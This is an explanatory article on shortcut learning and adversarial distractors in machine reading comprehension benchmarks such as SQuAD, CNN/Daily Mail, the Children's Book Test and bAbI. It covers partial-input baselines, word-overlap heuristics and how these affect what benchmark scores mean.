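# Adversarial distractors and shortcut answering in reading comprehension benchmarks

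## What a reading comprehension test measures, and what a shortcut is

A reading comprehension benchmark is a set of passages with questions and reference answers that researchers use to score how well a computer system answers questions from a text. Schools give pupils the same exercise, assuming that someone who can answer questions about an unfamiliar page has understood it. From 2016 on, researchers showed that this assumption is often wrong for machines. A system could find many of the reference answers from only part of the input, or by matching words between question and passage, and adding one misleading sentence to a passage could halve its score.

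Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension*, trace the first machine reading comprehension systems to the 1970s and the modern field to 2015, when datasets became large enough to train neural networks. They write the task as a function, A = F(C, Q), where the system receives a context C (the passage) and a question Q and must return the answer A. This notation assumes that the answer should depend on both the passage and the question.

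### Formats and scores

Benchmarks differ mainly in the form of the answer. Liu and colleagues distinguish four formats, each shown here with an example from a well-known dataset.

| Format | What the system returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze question | The word or name missing from a sentence | "producer X will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says" → ent193 (CNN/Daily Mail) |
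| Extractive question answering | A span of words from the passage | "What causes precipitation to fall?" → "gravity" (SQuAD) |
| Multiple choice | One of several options | "Dealing with used tissues properly is important because" → "it prevents the spread of colds and flu" (RACE) |
| Free answer | A reply in any wording | "Why did Rachel Carson write an obligation to endure?" → a sentence about the harm that pesticides do (MS MARCO) |

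The codes in the cloze example stand for people. CNN/Daily Mail replaced names with codes so that a system would have to find the answer in the article rather than recall it from elsewhere. Cloze questions are the easiest to produce, because a program can delete a word from an existing sentence, and they are easy to score. Free answers come closest to what people want from a machine, but automatic scoring is unreliable because two good answers may share few words. Extracted spans are a compromise between the two, which helps explain why so much of the research uses them.

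The most important extractive dataset here is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia. They paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight each answer in the text. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs, in which every answer is a span of its paragraph. The designers urged workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting, so they clearly saw the danger of questions that repeat the passage.

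SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision (the share of the predicted words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference words that are in the prediction) by their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

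Suppose the reference is "Denver Broncos" and the system returns "the Broncos". Scoring ignores articles, so the only predicted word is "Broncos". It appears in the reference, so precision is 1, but it is only one of the reference's two words, so recall is 1/2. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, while exact match is 0. Questions in the development and test sets have answers from at least three crowdworkers, and a prediction is scored against the reference it matches best, so if one worker had highlighted only "Broncos", both scores would be 1. A system's overall F1 is the average across questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 depends on shared words and not on meaning, so "Denver Nuggets", a basketball team, would score 0.5 on the same question.

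The usual human baseline is an F1 of 91.2 and an exact match of 82.3, as listed on the official leaderboard, where Stanford runs submitted systems on a hidden test set. These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one crowdworker's answer as the prediction and the others as references, which gave an F1 of 86.8 on the test questions and 90.5 on the development questions in the first release of the data. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, reports a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD, using a different method. Most of the mismatches that Rajpurkar and colleagues found involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". The human score therefore partly reflects how far people agree on where an answer begins and ends, and a system that beats it has not necessarily read better than a person.

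Researchers have used these tests on three generations of systems. Recurrent attention models, such as BiDAF (2016), process text word by word and choose an answer using attention, a learned weighting of the passage by its relevance to the question. Researchers train encoder models, such as BERT (2018), on large amounts of ordinary text and then fine-tune them on a dataset to pick answers from a passage. Large language models generate an answer from a prompt, usually without training on that dataset.

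Models surpassed the human F1 score during the change from recurrent to encoder models. On Stanford's leaderboard, a Microsoft ensemble (several models whose outputs are combined) scored 91.7 in September 2018, and a BERT ensemble scored 93.2 that October. Both generations learned the task from SQuAD's own training questions, so they could also have learned SQuAD's quirks.

### What counts as a shortcut

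A high score shows that a system reached the reference answers, but not how it reached them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy experiment, in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they broke the link between position and shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their shapes.

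More pictures with the original arrangement would not have exposed this, because sorting by position and sorting by shape give the same answers on all of them. Benchmarks have the same problem, since their makers normally draw the training and test questions from one source and split them at random. Any regularity the question writers left in the training set is also in the test set, and a rule that depends on it will score well on both.

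Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a statistical correlation in the data that lets a model score well without acquiring all the intended knowledge. Confusing the model's rule with the correlation in the dataset causes a good deal of misunderstanding about what the experiments prove. Here, such a correlation is called a cue, and a shortcut is a way of reaching the reference answer that relies on a cue, skips the reading the question should test, and fails when the cue is removed.

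Ho and colleagues give an example from SQuAD. According to a geology passage, finding "the key bed" may help determine whether a fault is a normal fault or a thrust fault. The question is what helps to determine if a fault is a normal fault or a thrust fault. A system can answer correctly without knowing what a fault is, by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and returning the phrase that stands where the question has "what". This method relies on lexical overlap, which means the words shared between a question and part of a passage.

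Whether taking a shortcut counts as a failure to read depends on what the question was meant to test. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and people take shortcuts too. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) starts from the observation that language learners can often answer correctly without reading the whole passage. But a learner who finds that skimming has failed can go back and read properly. Whether a system has another method to fall back on is an empirical question. Researchers can test this in two basic ways, by removing input that the system should need or by adding text that should make no difference.

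### Taking away input that should matter

If the answer depends on both the passage and the question, a model that receives only one of them should do badly. A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only the question, only the passage or, for multiple choice, only the options. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The experimenter removes everything except the chosen part from the training and test examples, trains a model from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set.

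In an extractive dataset, the system answers by selecting a span from the passage, so even a question-only test needs a passage of some kind. For theirs, Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, built passages of random words with the candidate answers scattered among them. For the passage-only test, they kept each passage with its answer and attached a random question. On SQuAD, F1 was 4.0 in the question-only test, 14.8 in the passage-only test and 79.1 with the full input.

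When a partial-input baseline scores well, the part of the input that remains must contain a cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) holds that such a score shows only that the dataset contains a cue, not that models use it. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) goes further and takes a good partial score to suggest that models learn to exploit the cue. The stricter position is safer because the baseline is a different model, trained without the rest of the input, so it had nothing else to rely on. A model with the whole passage available might rely on the same cue, or might have learned something better.

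A good partial score doesn't always mean that a question was carelessly written. The RACE question about used tissues is easy for anyone who knows how colds spread, with or without the passage. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* uses a system trained without passages to estimate how much can be answered from world knowledge alone. A question that can be answered this way still fails to test reading, but rewording its options won't help if the fact itself is common knowledge.

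A poor score on partial input does not prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts, though people have often assumed it does. Feng and colleagues showed this with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a system must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added a meaningless code word to each sentence. Code word A in the first sentence with B in the second meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, A with D meant neither, and so on through nine combinations, arranged so that every code word occurred with all three labels. A model given only one of the sentences learns nothing from its code word, but a model given both can read the label from the pair of code words and score perfectly without understanding either sentence. The altered dataset would pass both partial-input tests, even though a perfect score on it would not be evidence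 of comprehension.

Feng and colleagues also looked for cues of this kind in the unaltered SNLI data. A BERT classifier that received only the second sentence of each pair was right 70.1% of the time. When they added the last noun of the first sentence, accuracy rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously gotten wrong. In one of these examples, the added word was "camera" and the second sentence was "The young boy is crying". The classifier now correctly labeled the pair a contradiction. No person could have judged that from "camera", but in the training data children near a camera tend to be smiling.

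These are sentence pairs rather than passages with questions, but the same reasoning applies to SQuAD. Lexical overlap is a relation between the question and the passage, so a model given only one of them cannot detect it. Kaushik and Lipton took the low scores of such models on SQuAD as a sign of unusually careful design. Those scores rule out some crude cues, but they don't show whether a model can solve a question by matching words, as it can with the geology question.

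To learn whether a particular model uses a cue, the experimenter has to keep the model fixed and change its input. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* describes giving a system trained on full passages only a set percentage of the passage at test time. If the answers stay correct, the system did not need the rest. Wrong answers are harder to interpret, because the system was not trained on truncated passages and may just be handling unfamiliar input badly. Editing the cue is a more exact method. *Auditing Failure Attribution*, which concerns models that locate errors in the records of other AI systems, moves one cue and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) also uses altered examples to study models trained on the full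 input.

### Adding text that should not matter

A distractor is misleading text, added to a passage or already present in it, that leaves the correct answer unchanged. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used added distractors to test systems on SQuAD. Given a passage p, a question q and an answer a, they append a sentence s to the passage to get (p + s, q, a). The altered example is valid only if s does not contradict a, so that a person reading the longer passage would still give the original answer.

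In the best-known example from Jia and Liang (2017), the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage identifies him as John Elway. A distractor sentence added to the passage says that Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The BiDAF model answered correctly before the sentence was added and answered "Jeff Dean" afterward. Adding such sentences lowered the average F1 score of sixteen systems from 75 to 36.

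A fall like this is evidence about the models, which a partial-input baseline cannot provide. It shows that these systems did not reliably distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles it. It shows less about the dataset, only that the ordinary SQuAD questions seldom required that distinction, since the systems could not otherwise have scored so well on them. The inference holds only if people still find the right answer, so a test of this kind needs a human check. If people also get it wrong, the added sentence may have changed the answer or made the passage unclear.

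Even when a distractor is valid, the cause of an error can be unclear. The system may have followed the overlapping words, favoured the end of the passage, or reacted to text unlike anything in its training data. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing several kinds of added sentence in several positions, but not from one average score.

A score that holds steady is even weaker evidence, since it reflects only the distractors in the test. If the misleading sentence always comes last, a system that has learned another shortcut, ignoring the last sentence of every passage, will not be misled by it.

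## Fill-in-the-blank datasets, and models given only the question or only the passage

The first reading comprehension datasets big enough to train neural networks consisted of cloze (fill-in-the-blank) questions, because a program can generate hundreds of thousands of them. Kaushik and Lipton point out that this also lets researchers publish and adopt a dataset before anyone has spent much time reading it. When people read the questions closely, or gave a model only the question or only the passage, they found that several of these datasets required much less reading than their designers had intended.

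### News summaries with the names taken out

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, made cloze questions from news articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites. Both sites published a few bullet points with each article that summarized it in new wording. A program turned each bullet point into a question by blanking out one name, with the article as the passage and the missing name as the answer. About 300,000 articles yielded more than 1.2 million training questions. The average article had nearly 800 words and mentioned about 26 entities (people, places, organizations and other named things), any of which could be the answer.

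Names let a model fill in some blanks without reading the article. Hermann and colleagues cite three Daily Mail headlines, about a bra that helps "beat breast X", whether saccharin could help beat X, and whether fish oils can fight prostate X. A simple language model trained on the newspaper would fill in "cancer" in all three, because the Daily Mail so often reports on things that might fight cancer.

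To prevent this, they disguised the entities. A coreference program (one that works out which expressions refer to the same thing) grouped all the mentions of each entity. A second program replaced every mention with a marker, such as ent212 for Jeremy Clarkson. They then reshuffled the markers whenever a model loaded the example, so nothing the model learned about ent212 in one article would help with the next.

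Hermann and colleagues concluded that a system could now answer only by using the passage, and that scores on the two datasets therefore measured reading comprehension. The second claim doesn't follow, because a system can use a passage with very little understanding, as some of their own baselines did. Always choosing the entity that the article mentions most often was right 33.2% of the time on the CNN test set, and excluding entities already named in the question raised this to 39.3%. Another baseline, a word-distance rule, places the question over the article so that the blank falls on each candidate in turn, then picks the candidate with the question's words closest around it. It scored 50.9% on CNN and 55.5% on the Daily Mail, where the best neural networks scored 63.8% and 69.0%.

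One of their examples shows why the rule works. The question says that Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown. The article says that he is "good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson". The bullet points often kept enough of the article's wording for a program to find the right place in it, even though they did not copy whole sentences.

### Eight features and a hundred questions

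Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, suspected that a conventional program could do much better than these baselines. They built one that describes each candidate entity by eight kinds of feature:

1. whether the entity occurs in the passage;
2. whether it occurs in the question;
3. how often it occurs in the passage;
4. where it first occurs in the passage;
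5. whether the one or two words on either side of the blank also stand beside the entity (n-gram match);
6. how far the question's main words are from the entity, on average, when the blank is laid over it (word distance);
7. whether it shares a sentence with another entity or a verb from the question;
8. whether it has the same grammatical link to some word as the blank has in the question (dependency parse match).

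For a passage p and question q, these features form a vector f(e) for each candidate e. Training looks for weights θ that rank the correct answer a above every other entity in the passage:

θ·f(a) > θ·f(e), for every candidate e other than a

The formula is a weighted sum, but Chen and colleagues used a ranking algorithm based on decision trees, which can also learn combinations of features.

The program scored 67.9% on CNN, about four points more than Hermann and colleagues' best network, and 68.3% on the Daily Mail, less than a point behind. Apart from the grammatical parse, its features are entity counts, entity positions and word matches.

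Chen and colleagues tested which features mattered by removing them one at a time and retraining the model. On the CNN development set, accuracy was 67.1% with all eight features, 60.5% without n-gram match, and 63.7% without frequency. Removing any other feature lowered accuracy by less than two points. A feature can be useful even if removing it has little effect, because the remaining features may compensate for its absence. Removing word distance lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, yet a rule that uses word distance alone answers about half of the questions correctly.

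They also simplified one of the neural networks that Hermann and colleagues had designed. It turns each passage word, in its context, into a vector pᵢ and the whole question into a vector q. It then gives each word a weight αᵢ that depends on how well the two vectors match, and adds up the passage vectors in those proportions:

αᵢ = softmaxᵢ(qᵀWpᵢ), o = Σ αᵢpᵢ

W is a matrix learned in training, and the softmax makes the weights add up to 1. The network answers with the entity in the passage that best fits o. It reached 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on the Daily Mail after Chen and colleagues renumbered the markers by order of appearance. A network in *The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) used even less of the text. It compared only the five words around the blank with the five around each mention of a candidate, and still got 66.8% on CNN.

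These scores could mean that the networks were good at reading comprehension or that the questions were easy. To find out, Chen and colleagues took 100 random questions from the CNN development set and sorted them by what was needed to answer each one. A question that fit two categories went into the one listed first.

| Category | Questions | Feature program correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
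| Exact match: the words around the blank also surround the answer in the article | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrase: one sentence says the same thing in other words | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue: no full match, but some shared words or ideas | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Multiple sentences needed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coreference error in preparing the data | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

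Chen and colleagues found only two questions in their sample that needed several sentences, although Hermann and colleagues had thought that most would. Nearly all the others that a person could answer required finding the one relevant sentence among about thirty and reading off the name. The network's advantage over the feature program came mostly from paraphrases. In one question, X says he understands why someone won't play at his tournament, and the article quotes X as saying that this player had called "personally to let me know". Recognizing that these describe the same event is part of reading, so the CNN questions do test some reading ability, but they seldom require more than one such match.

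Chen and colleagues judged the 25 questions in the last two categories to be practically unanswerable, and so estimated a ceiling of about 75% accuracy. Disguising the names caused some of the problems. In one question, a rapper cancels a show for an organization that had been given two different markers, so the article and the question no longer appear to mention the same group. The estimate is rough, because sampling error alone gives a range of about 67% to 83% with 100 questions, and a system can guess correctly on a bad question. An ensemble of five of their networks got 77.6% on the full test set. Still, the network had answered 69 of the 73 questions solvable from a single sentence, which left little room for a better system to score higher.

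### A missing word in a children's story

Hill and colleagues had instead left names in their own dataset, the Children's Book Test, because they wanted models to use background knowledge as well as the text. For each example, a program took 21 consecutive sentences from a children's book on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The first 20 are the passage, and the 21st, with one word removed, is the question. The system chooses the missing word from ten candidates, and the wrong ones are normally random words of the same type from the passage. The dataset has 669,343 training questions and 10,000 test questions.

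In the example Hill and colleagues give, a new teacher named Esther hears from Mr. Baxter that Mr. Cropper opposed hiring her and that the boys may give her trouble. Mr. Cropper then overtakes her on the road, drives her home and is charming. The 21st sentence is "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little." The answer is Baxter, and a reader can be sure of it only by remembering who warned Esther. But the word "Mr." rules out eight of the ten candidates, including "Esther", "fingers" and "spite", so someone who has never seen the story has an even chance of guessing correctly.

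The missing word can be a name, a common noun, a verb or a preposition. Fifteen native English speakers tried a tenth of the test questions, some seeing only the 21st sentence and others the whole story. The table compares their scores with those of a recurrent language model, which predicts words from the surrounding text.

| Missing word | People, question only | People, with story | Language model, question only | Language model, with story |
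|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 52.0% | 81.6% | 40.8% | 41.8% |
| Common noun | 64.4% | 81.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Verb | 71.6% | 82.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Preposition | 67.6% | 70.8% | 80.2% | 79.1% |

Reading the story raised people's scores by almost 30 points when the missing word was a name, but by only about 3 when it was a preposition. The words next to a gap usually show whether it needs "on" or "at", but they seldom show which character the sentence is about. Adding the story barely improved the language model's score for any type of word. The model still outscored people on prepositions, even people who had read the story. Hill and colleagues suspect that several prepositions were sometimes acceptable and that people chose the less common one.

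The verb and preposition questions in the Children's Book Test mostly measure how well a system predicts words within a sentence. Later researchers often used only the other two question types. *Dependent Gated Reading for Cloze-Style Question Answering (2018)*, for example, leaves out verbs and prepositions because simple language models had already matched people on them.

### Two attempts to make matching harder

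In CNN/Daily Mail, the question summarizes the passage, so the two tend to share words. To weaken that link, *Who did What* (Onishi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) took the question and passage from different news articles about the same events. A program blanked out a person's name in the first sentence of one article, then used a search engine to find a second article that mentioned the person and was published within two weeks of the first. The program rejected any article with a sentence that shared more than 78% of its words with the question, or that repeated the five words on either side of the blank, which excluded many of the exact matches that made CNN easy. The model being tested chooses among two to five people named in the passage.

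Onishi and colleagues also filtered out questions that simple rules could answer. Before filtering, picking the first person mentioned was right 60% of the time, and picking the person mentioned most often was right 61% of the time. A language model based on short runs of words scored 53%, and choosing the most common surname scored 43%. They removed 49.9% of the questions, as few as they could, to bring all four scores down to about 32%, the level of random guessing. Two people then correctly answered 84 of a sample of 100 questions.

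Unlike the dataset from Hermann and colleagues, Who did What kept the names, so its questions can sometimes be answered from outside knowledge. In one sample question, the Tottenham manager might let XXX leave if "the Bulgaria striker" makes it clear that he is unhappy, and the options are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov. A soccer fan, or a model that has learned that Berbatov played for Bulgaria, can answer without the passage. Large language models have memorized far more facts of this kind than earlier models had.

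*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a dataset of twenty tasks that uses synthetic stories instead of real text. Each task is meant to test one skill in the simplest possible way. A program simulates a small world, typically with four characters, six places and three objects, and generates a story from what the characters do. Because the program tracks the state of this world, it can also generate the correct answer to every question. In an example from task 2, John is in the playground, he picks up the football, and Bob goes to the kitchen. To answer where the football is, the system must combine the first two facts. Other tasks involve counting, negation, relative size or a character's motives.

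Weston and colleagues hoped that success or failure on a task would be unambiguous evidence about one ability. This requires that models have no other way to succeed, but a world with a vocabulary of about 150 words can be so predictable that they may have one.

### Taking away the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton applied the question-only and passage-only tests described earlier to these datasets and to SQuAD, replacing the missing half with random material. Where a model had to choose from words in the passage, the question-only version still had access to the candidates, but their positions gave no information about the answer.

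The scores below come from a strong recent network for most of the datasets. For bAbI and for the verbs and prepositions of the Children's Book Test, they come from a simpler memory network, which stores pieces of the passage and looks up the ones that match the question. Scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for all other datasets.

| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
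| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The question-only model correctly answered half of the Children's Book Test questions about names, about the same share as people who hadn't seen the story. It also beat 16 of the 19 results that Hill and colleagues had reported for these questions, many of them from models given the whole story. On verbs and prepositions, the memory network did slightly better without the story than with it.

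The passage-only result for Who-did-What is more surprising. A model with no usable question got 52.2%, compared with 32% for random guessing, even though Onishi and colleagues had suppressed the rules that choose the first or most frequent person. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the model had memorized things about particular people, since the dataset keeps their names. Their experiment does not test that explanation, but the score shows that suppressing four simple rules had left other cues in place.

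CNN did better, and Kaushik and Lipton call it the most carefully designed of the cloze datasets they tested. A model given only the passage still gets 38.3%, far above chance with about 26 candidates. Much of that probably comes from picking frequent entities, since always choosing the most frequent one gets 33.2%. The 25.6% from the question alone is harder to explain, because shuffling the entity markers should make the question nearly useless by itself, except for ruling out the entities it mentions.

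For bAbI, passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. This selection includes some of the most telling results.

| bAbI task | Sample question | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Two supporting facts | Where is the football? | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| 3. Three supporting facts | Where was the apple before the kitchen? | 39% | 22% | 60% |
| 5. Three-argument relations | Who gave the cake to Fred? | 99% | 34% | 31% |
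| 7. Counting | How many objects is Daniel holding? | 94% | 48% | 85% |
| 13. Compound coreference | Where is Daniel? | 94% | 18% | 94% |
| 16. Basic induction | What color is Greg? | 48% | 26% | 47% |
| 18. Size reasoning | Will the box fit in the suitcase? | 93% | 91% | 53% |
| 20. Motivations | Why did John go to the kitchen? | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Kaushik and Lipton don't analyze the individual tasks, but the sample stories suggest some reasons. In the story for task 2, the football is the only object, so a model can guess the question. In task 20, people go to the kitchen because they are hungry, so a question that mentions the kitchen reveals the reason. The 91% for size reasoning without a story suggests that some things were bigger than others in nearly every story.

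Some of these comparisons are weaker evidence against bAbI than others. A score of about 50% means little on a yes/no task such as size reasoning. On task 16, the passage-only model matched the full model, but the full model had mostly failed to learn the task. On task 3, the full model did worse than the one with random questions, which reflects that network and its training more than the stories. The clearest cases are tasks 2, 7, 13 and 20, where a model scored between 85% and 100% without the right question, so success on any of them can't show that a system has the skill the task was named for. Task 5 is a better test, since the model got not much more than a third of the answers right from either half of the input.

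Researchers still use bAbI. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) describes it as suitable for systematic evaluation but notes that its small vocabulary may limit how far results generalize. *BABILong* (2024), a long-text reading test based on bAbI, evaluated 38 language models on the first five tasks. At the shortest text length, most of them scored above 70% on tasks 1 and 5, but tasks 2 and 3 were the hardest for most models. Kaushik and Lipton's memory network had scored 86% and 60% on those two tasks without the right question. One likely reason for the difference is that the memory network was trained on many stories from the same generator and could learn its patterns, whereas most of the language models answered from a prompt. A task that is easy for a model trained on the dataset can therefore still be a reasonable test for one that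 was not.

### One sentence out of twenty

A partial-input baseline can keep part of the passage. Kaushik and Lipton also gave a memory network only the last of the twenty sentences in each Children's Book Test story and compared it with the same kind of network given all twenty.

| Missing word | All twenty sentences | Last sentence only |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Common noun | 31.6% | 24.8% |
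| Verb | 48.8% | 45.0% |
| Preposition | 34.1% | 37.9% |

Removing nineteen sentences did not change accuracy on names, slightly raised it on prepositions, and lowered it by about 4 points on verbs and 7 on common nouns. Kaushik and Lipton overstate the result when they conclude in their published abstract that only the last sentence is needed for accurate prediction. With ten options, 22.6% is only about twice the accuracy of random guessing, and their better network scored 74.9% on names with the full story.

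They do not explain why the answer types differ, but the results of Hill and colleagues offer a good explanation. A preposition depends mainly on the words next to it in the question, so earlier sentences add little and may distract a weak model. Most of a verb's context is also in its own sentence, which fits the high question-only scores for verbs.

Names need a different explanation, because the story helped people more with names than with any other type of word. The network was probably the limit, since this version stored the story as whole sentences, a format Hill and colleagues had found very poor for names. A similar network of theirs got 31.8% with whole sentences and 66.6% when it stored short windows of words around each candidate and was trained with a method suited to them. If a network can't find the right name in twenty sentences, removing nineteen of them won't lower its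 score. For common nouns, the earlier sentences apparently gave the network some help, so removing them did lower its score.

The twentieth sentence of the story about Esther, "Esther felt relieved", mentions neither Mr. Baxter nor Mr. Cropper. A person who saw only that sentence and the question could at best guess between the two men. The last-sentence result is therefore good evidence of what one kind of network used, but weak evidence that the earlier sentences were unnecessary.

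### When the baseline fails

A low partial-input score does not show that a dataset requires careful reading, as Feng and colleagues demonstrated with their code words. CNN is an example from a real dataset. Models given only the question or only the passage score at most 38.3%, about 40 points below the full score, but Chen and colleagues had reached 67.9% with eight simple features. The most important feature was whether the words around the blank also appear around a candidate. Neither partial-input baseline could detect this cue, because doing so requires comparing the question with the passage.

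Feng and colleagues describe a partial-input baseline as a test of one hypothesis about how a model might solve the dataset trivially, so if the baseline performs poorly, its failure rules out only that shortcut.

The same limit applies when designers use simple models to filter their questions. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers chose the wrong options to defeat a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, given the full input, soon solved it easily. Feng and colleagues suggest that such filtering may make questions just hard enough for the filtering models, without removing the patterns that a stronger model can find. Designers also can't test for every possible shortcut because, as Feng and colleagues observe, anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

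## Word overlap, answer type and answer position in SQuAD

SQuAD did much better than most of the cloze datasets on the partial-input tests, but it has two strong cues that those tests miss because using the cues requires both the question and the passage. The question word usually indicates the type of answer, and the answer is usually near passage words that also appear in the question.

### Answer type and nearby words

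Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, combined the two cues into one heuristic, which works like this:

1. Infer the answer type from the question word. "Who" asks for a person, "when" for a time and "how many" for a number. After "what" or "which", the next noun gives the type, as in "what year".
2. Collect every span of that type in the passage.
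3. Return the span closest to the question's words.

In an invented example, the passage reads, "Harwick opened its first library in 1884. Fire destroyed the building in 1911, and readers waited until 1920 for a replacement." The question "When did Harwick open its first library?" has three candidate dates. The heuristic correctly returns 1884 because "Harwick", "opened", "first" and "library" all come just before it.

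If the question is instead "When did Harwick get its second library?", the candidates are the same and "Harwick" and "library" are still next to 1884, so the heuristic returns 1884 again. The correct answer is 1920. To find it, a reader has to understand that a replacement for the first library is a second library.

Weissenborn and colleagues give a real example in which the heuristic succeeds on a question that looks hard. The question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first mentions building activity in palaces and churches generally, and only later lists three buildings with their dates. A person would connect the two statements, but the heuristic picks the dates printed after the church's name.

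### FastQA

Weissenborn and colleagues built two models to see how far these cues could go. The first follows the heuristic closely. It considers every span of up to ten words, from a start s to an end e, and adds two scores:

g(s, e) = g_type(s, e) + g_context(s, e)

The type score depends on how well the span and its neighbouring words fit the type of answer the question asks for. The context score depends on how many question words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the span.

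The second model, FastQA, uses a recurrent network to process the passage, with two extra numbers attached to each word. The first is 1 if the word occurs in the question and 0 if it doesn't. The second also counts related words and gives more weight to words that are rare in the passage. These numbers replace the elaborate word-by-word comparison of question and passage that was the main feature of rivals such as BiDAF.

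| Model | F1 on SQuAD development set |
|---|---|
| Heuristic-like model | 56.2 |
| Recurrent network without the two numbers | 58.2 |
| Recurrent network with the yes/no number | 71.8 |
| Recurrent network with both numbers | 74.9 |
| FastQA (also uses the spelling of each word) | 76.3 |

Marking which passage words occur in the question raised F1 by 13.6 points. On the hidden test set, FastQA had an F1 of 77.1, compared with 77.3 for BiDAF and 77.9 for the best competing single model on the leaderboard in late December 2016.

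Weissenborn and colleagues then inspected a sample of FastQA's answers and found that 44 of 50 correct answers fit the heuristic, while 35 of 55 errors came directly from applying it. The errors are better evidence that FastQA relies on the heuristic, because a careful reader would also give the 44 correct answers. When asked which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged in order to support Buddhism, for example, FastQA answered "Tibetan", which is right beside "Buddhism" in the passage. The correct answer was Taoism.

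They concluded that FastQA, and probably other models, mostly learn the heuristic. But in the table, FastQA scored 20 points more than the model that follows the heuristic most closely. Some of that gain may come from recognizing names and dates better, which recurrent networks do well, but FastQA must have learned something beyond answer type and proximity.

### How much of the passage a question needs

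The heuristic depends on the answer being close to the matching words. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) read 50 random questions from the SQuAD development set to see how much of the passage each required. One sentence was enough for 45 questions, two sentences for three, and one question needed three or more. The last question could not be answered from the passage alone because it required knowing that Charles Dickens was a Victorian author. One sentence was therefore enough for 92% of the answerable questions, although with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

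Min and colleagues trained DCN+, a strong SQuAD model of the time, on just the sentence that contains the answer. Its F1 was 85.1, compared with 83.1 when it had the full passage. Supplying the right sentence means the model doesn't have to find it, but finding it is often easy. A standard search-engine measure of word overlap ranked that sentence first 81.2% of the time, and a selector they trained did so 91.2% of the time.

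A question that needs only one sentence can still test reading. One passage says that Denver's defense sacked Newton seven times and forced him into three turnovers, and the question asks for the number of turnovers. DCN+ answered incorrectly even when given only that sentence. Min and colleagues examined 50 cases where DCN+ had the right sentence but did not return the exact reference answer. In 29 of them, its answer was acceptable but worded differently, and in 17, the sentence or question was complex, as in the Newton example.

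### Easy and hard questions in twelve datasets

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, looked for answer-type and word-overlap cues in twelve datasets. To test for answer type, they gave a system only the first one, two or four words of each question. The system was BiDAF for extracted and free answers, and a similar attention model for multiple choice. To test for overlap, they found the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question and checked whether it contained the answer.

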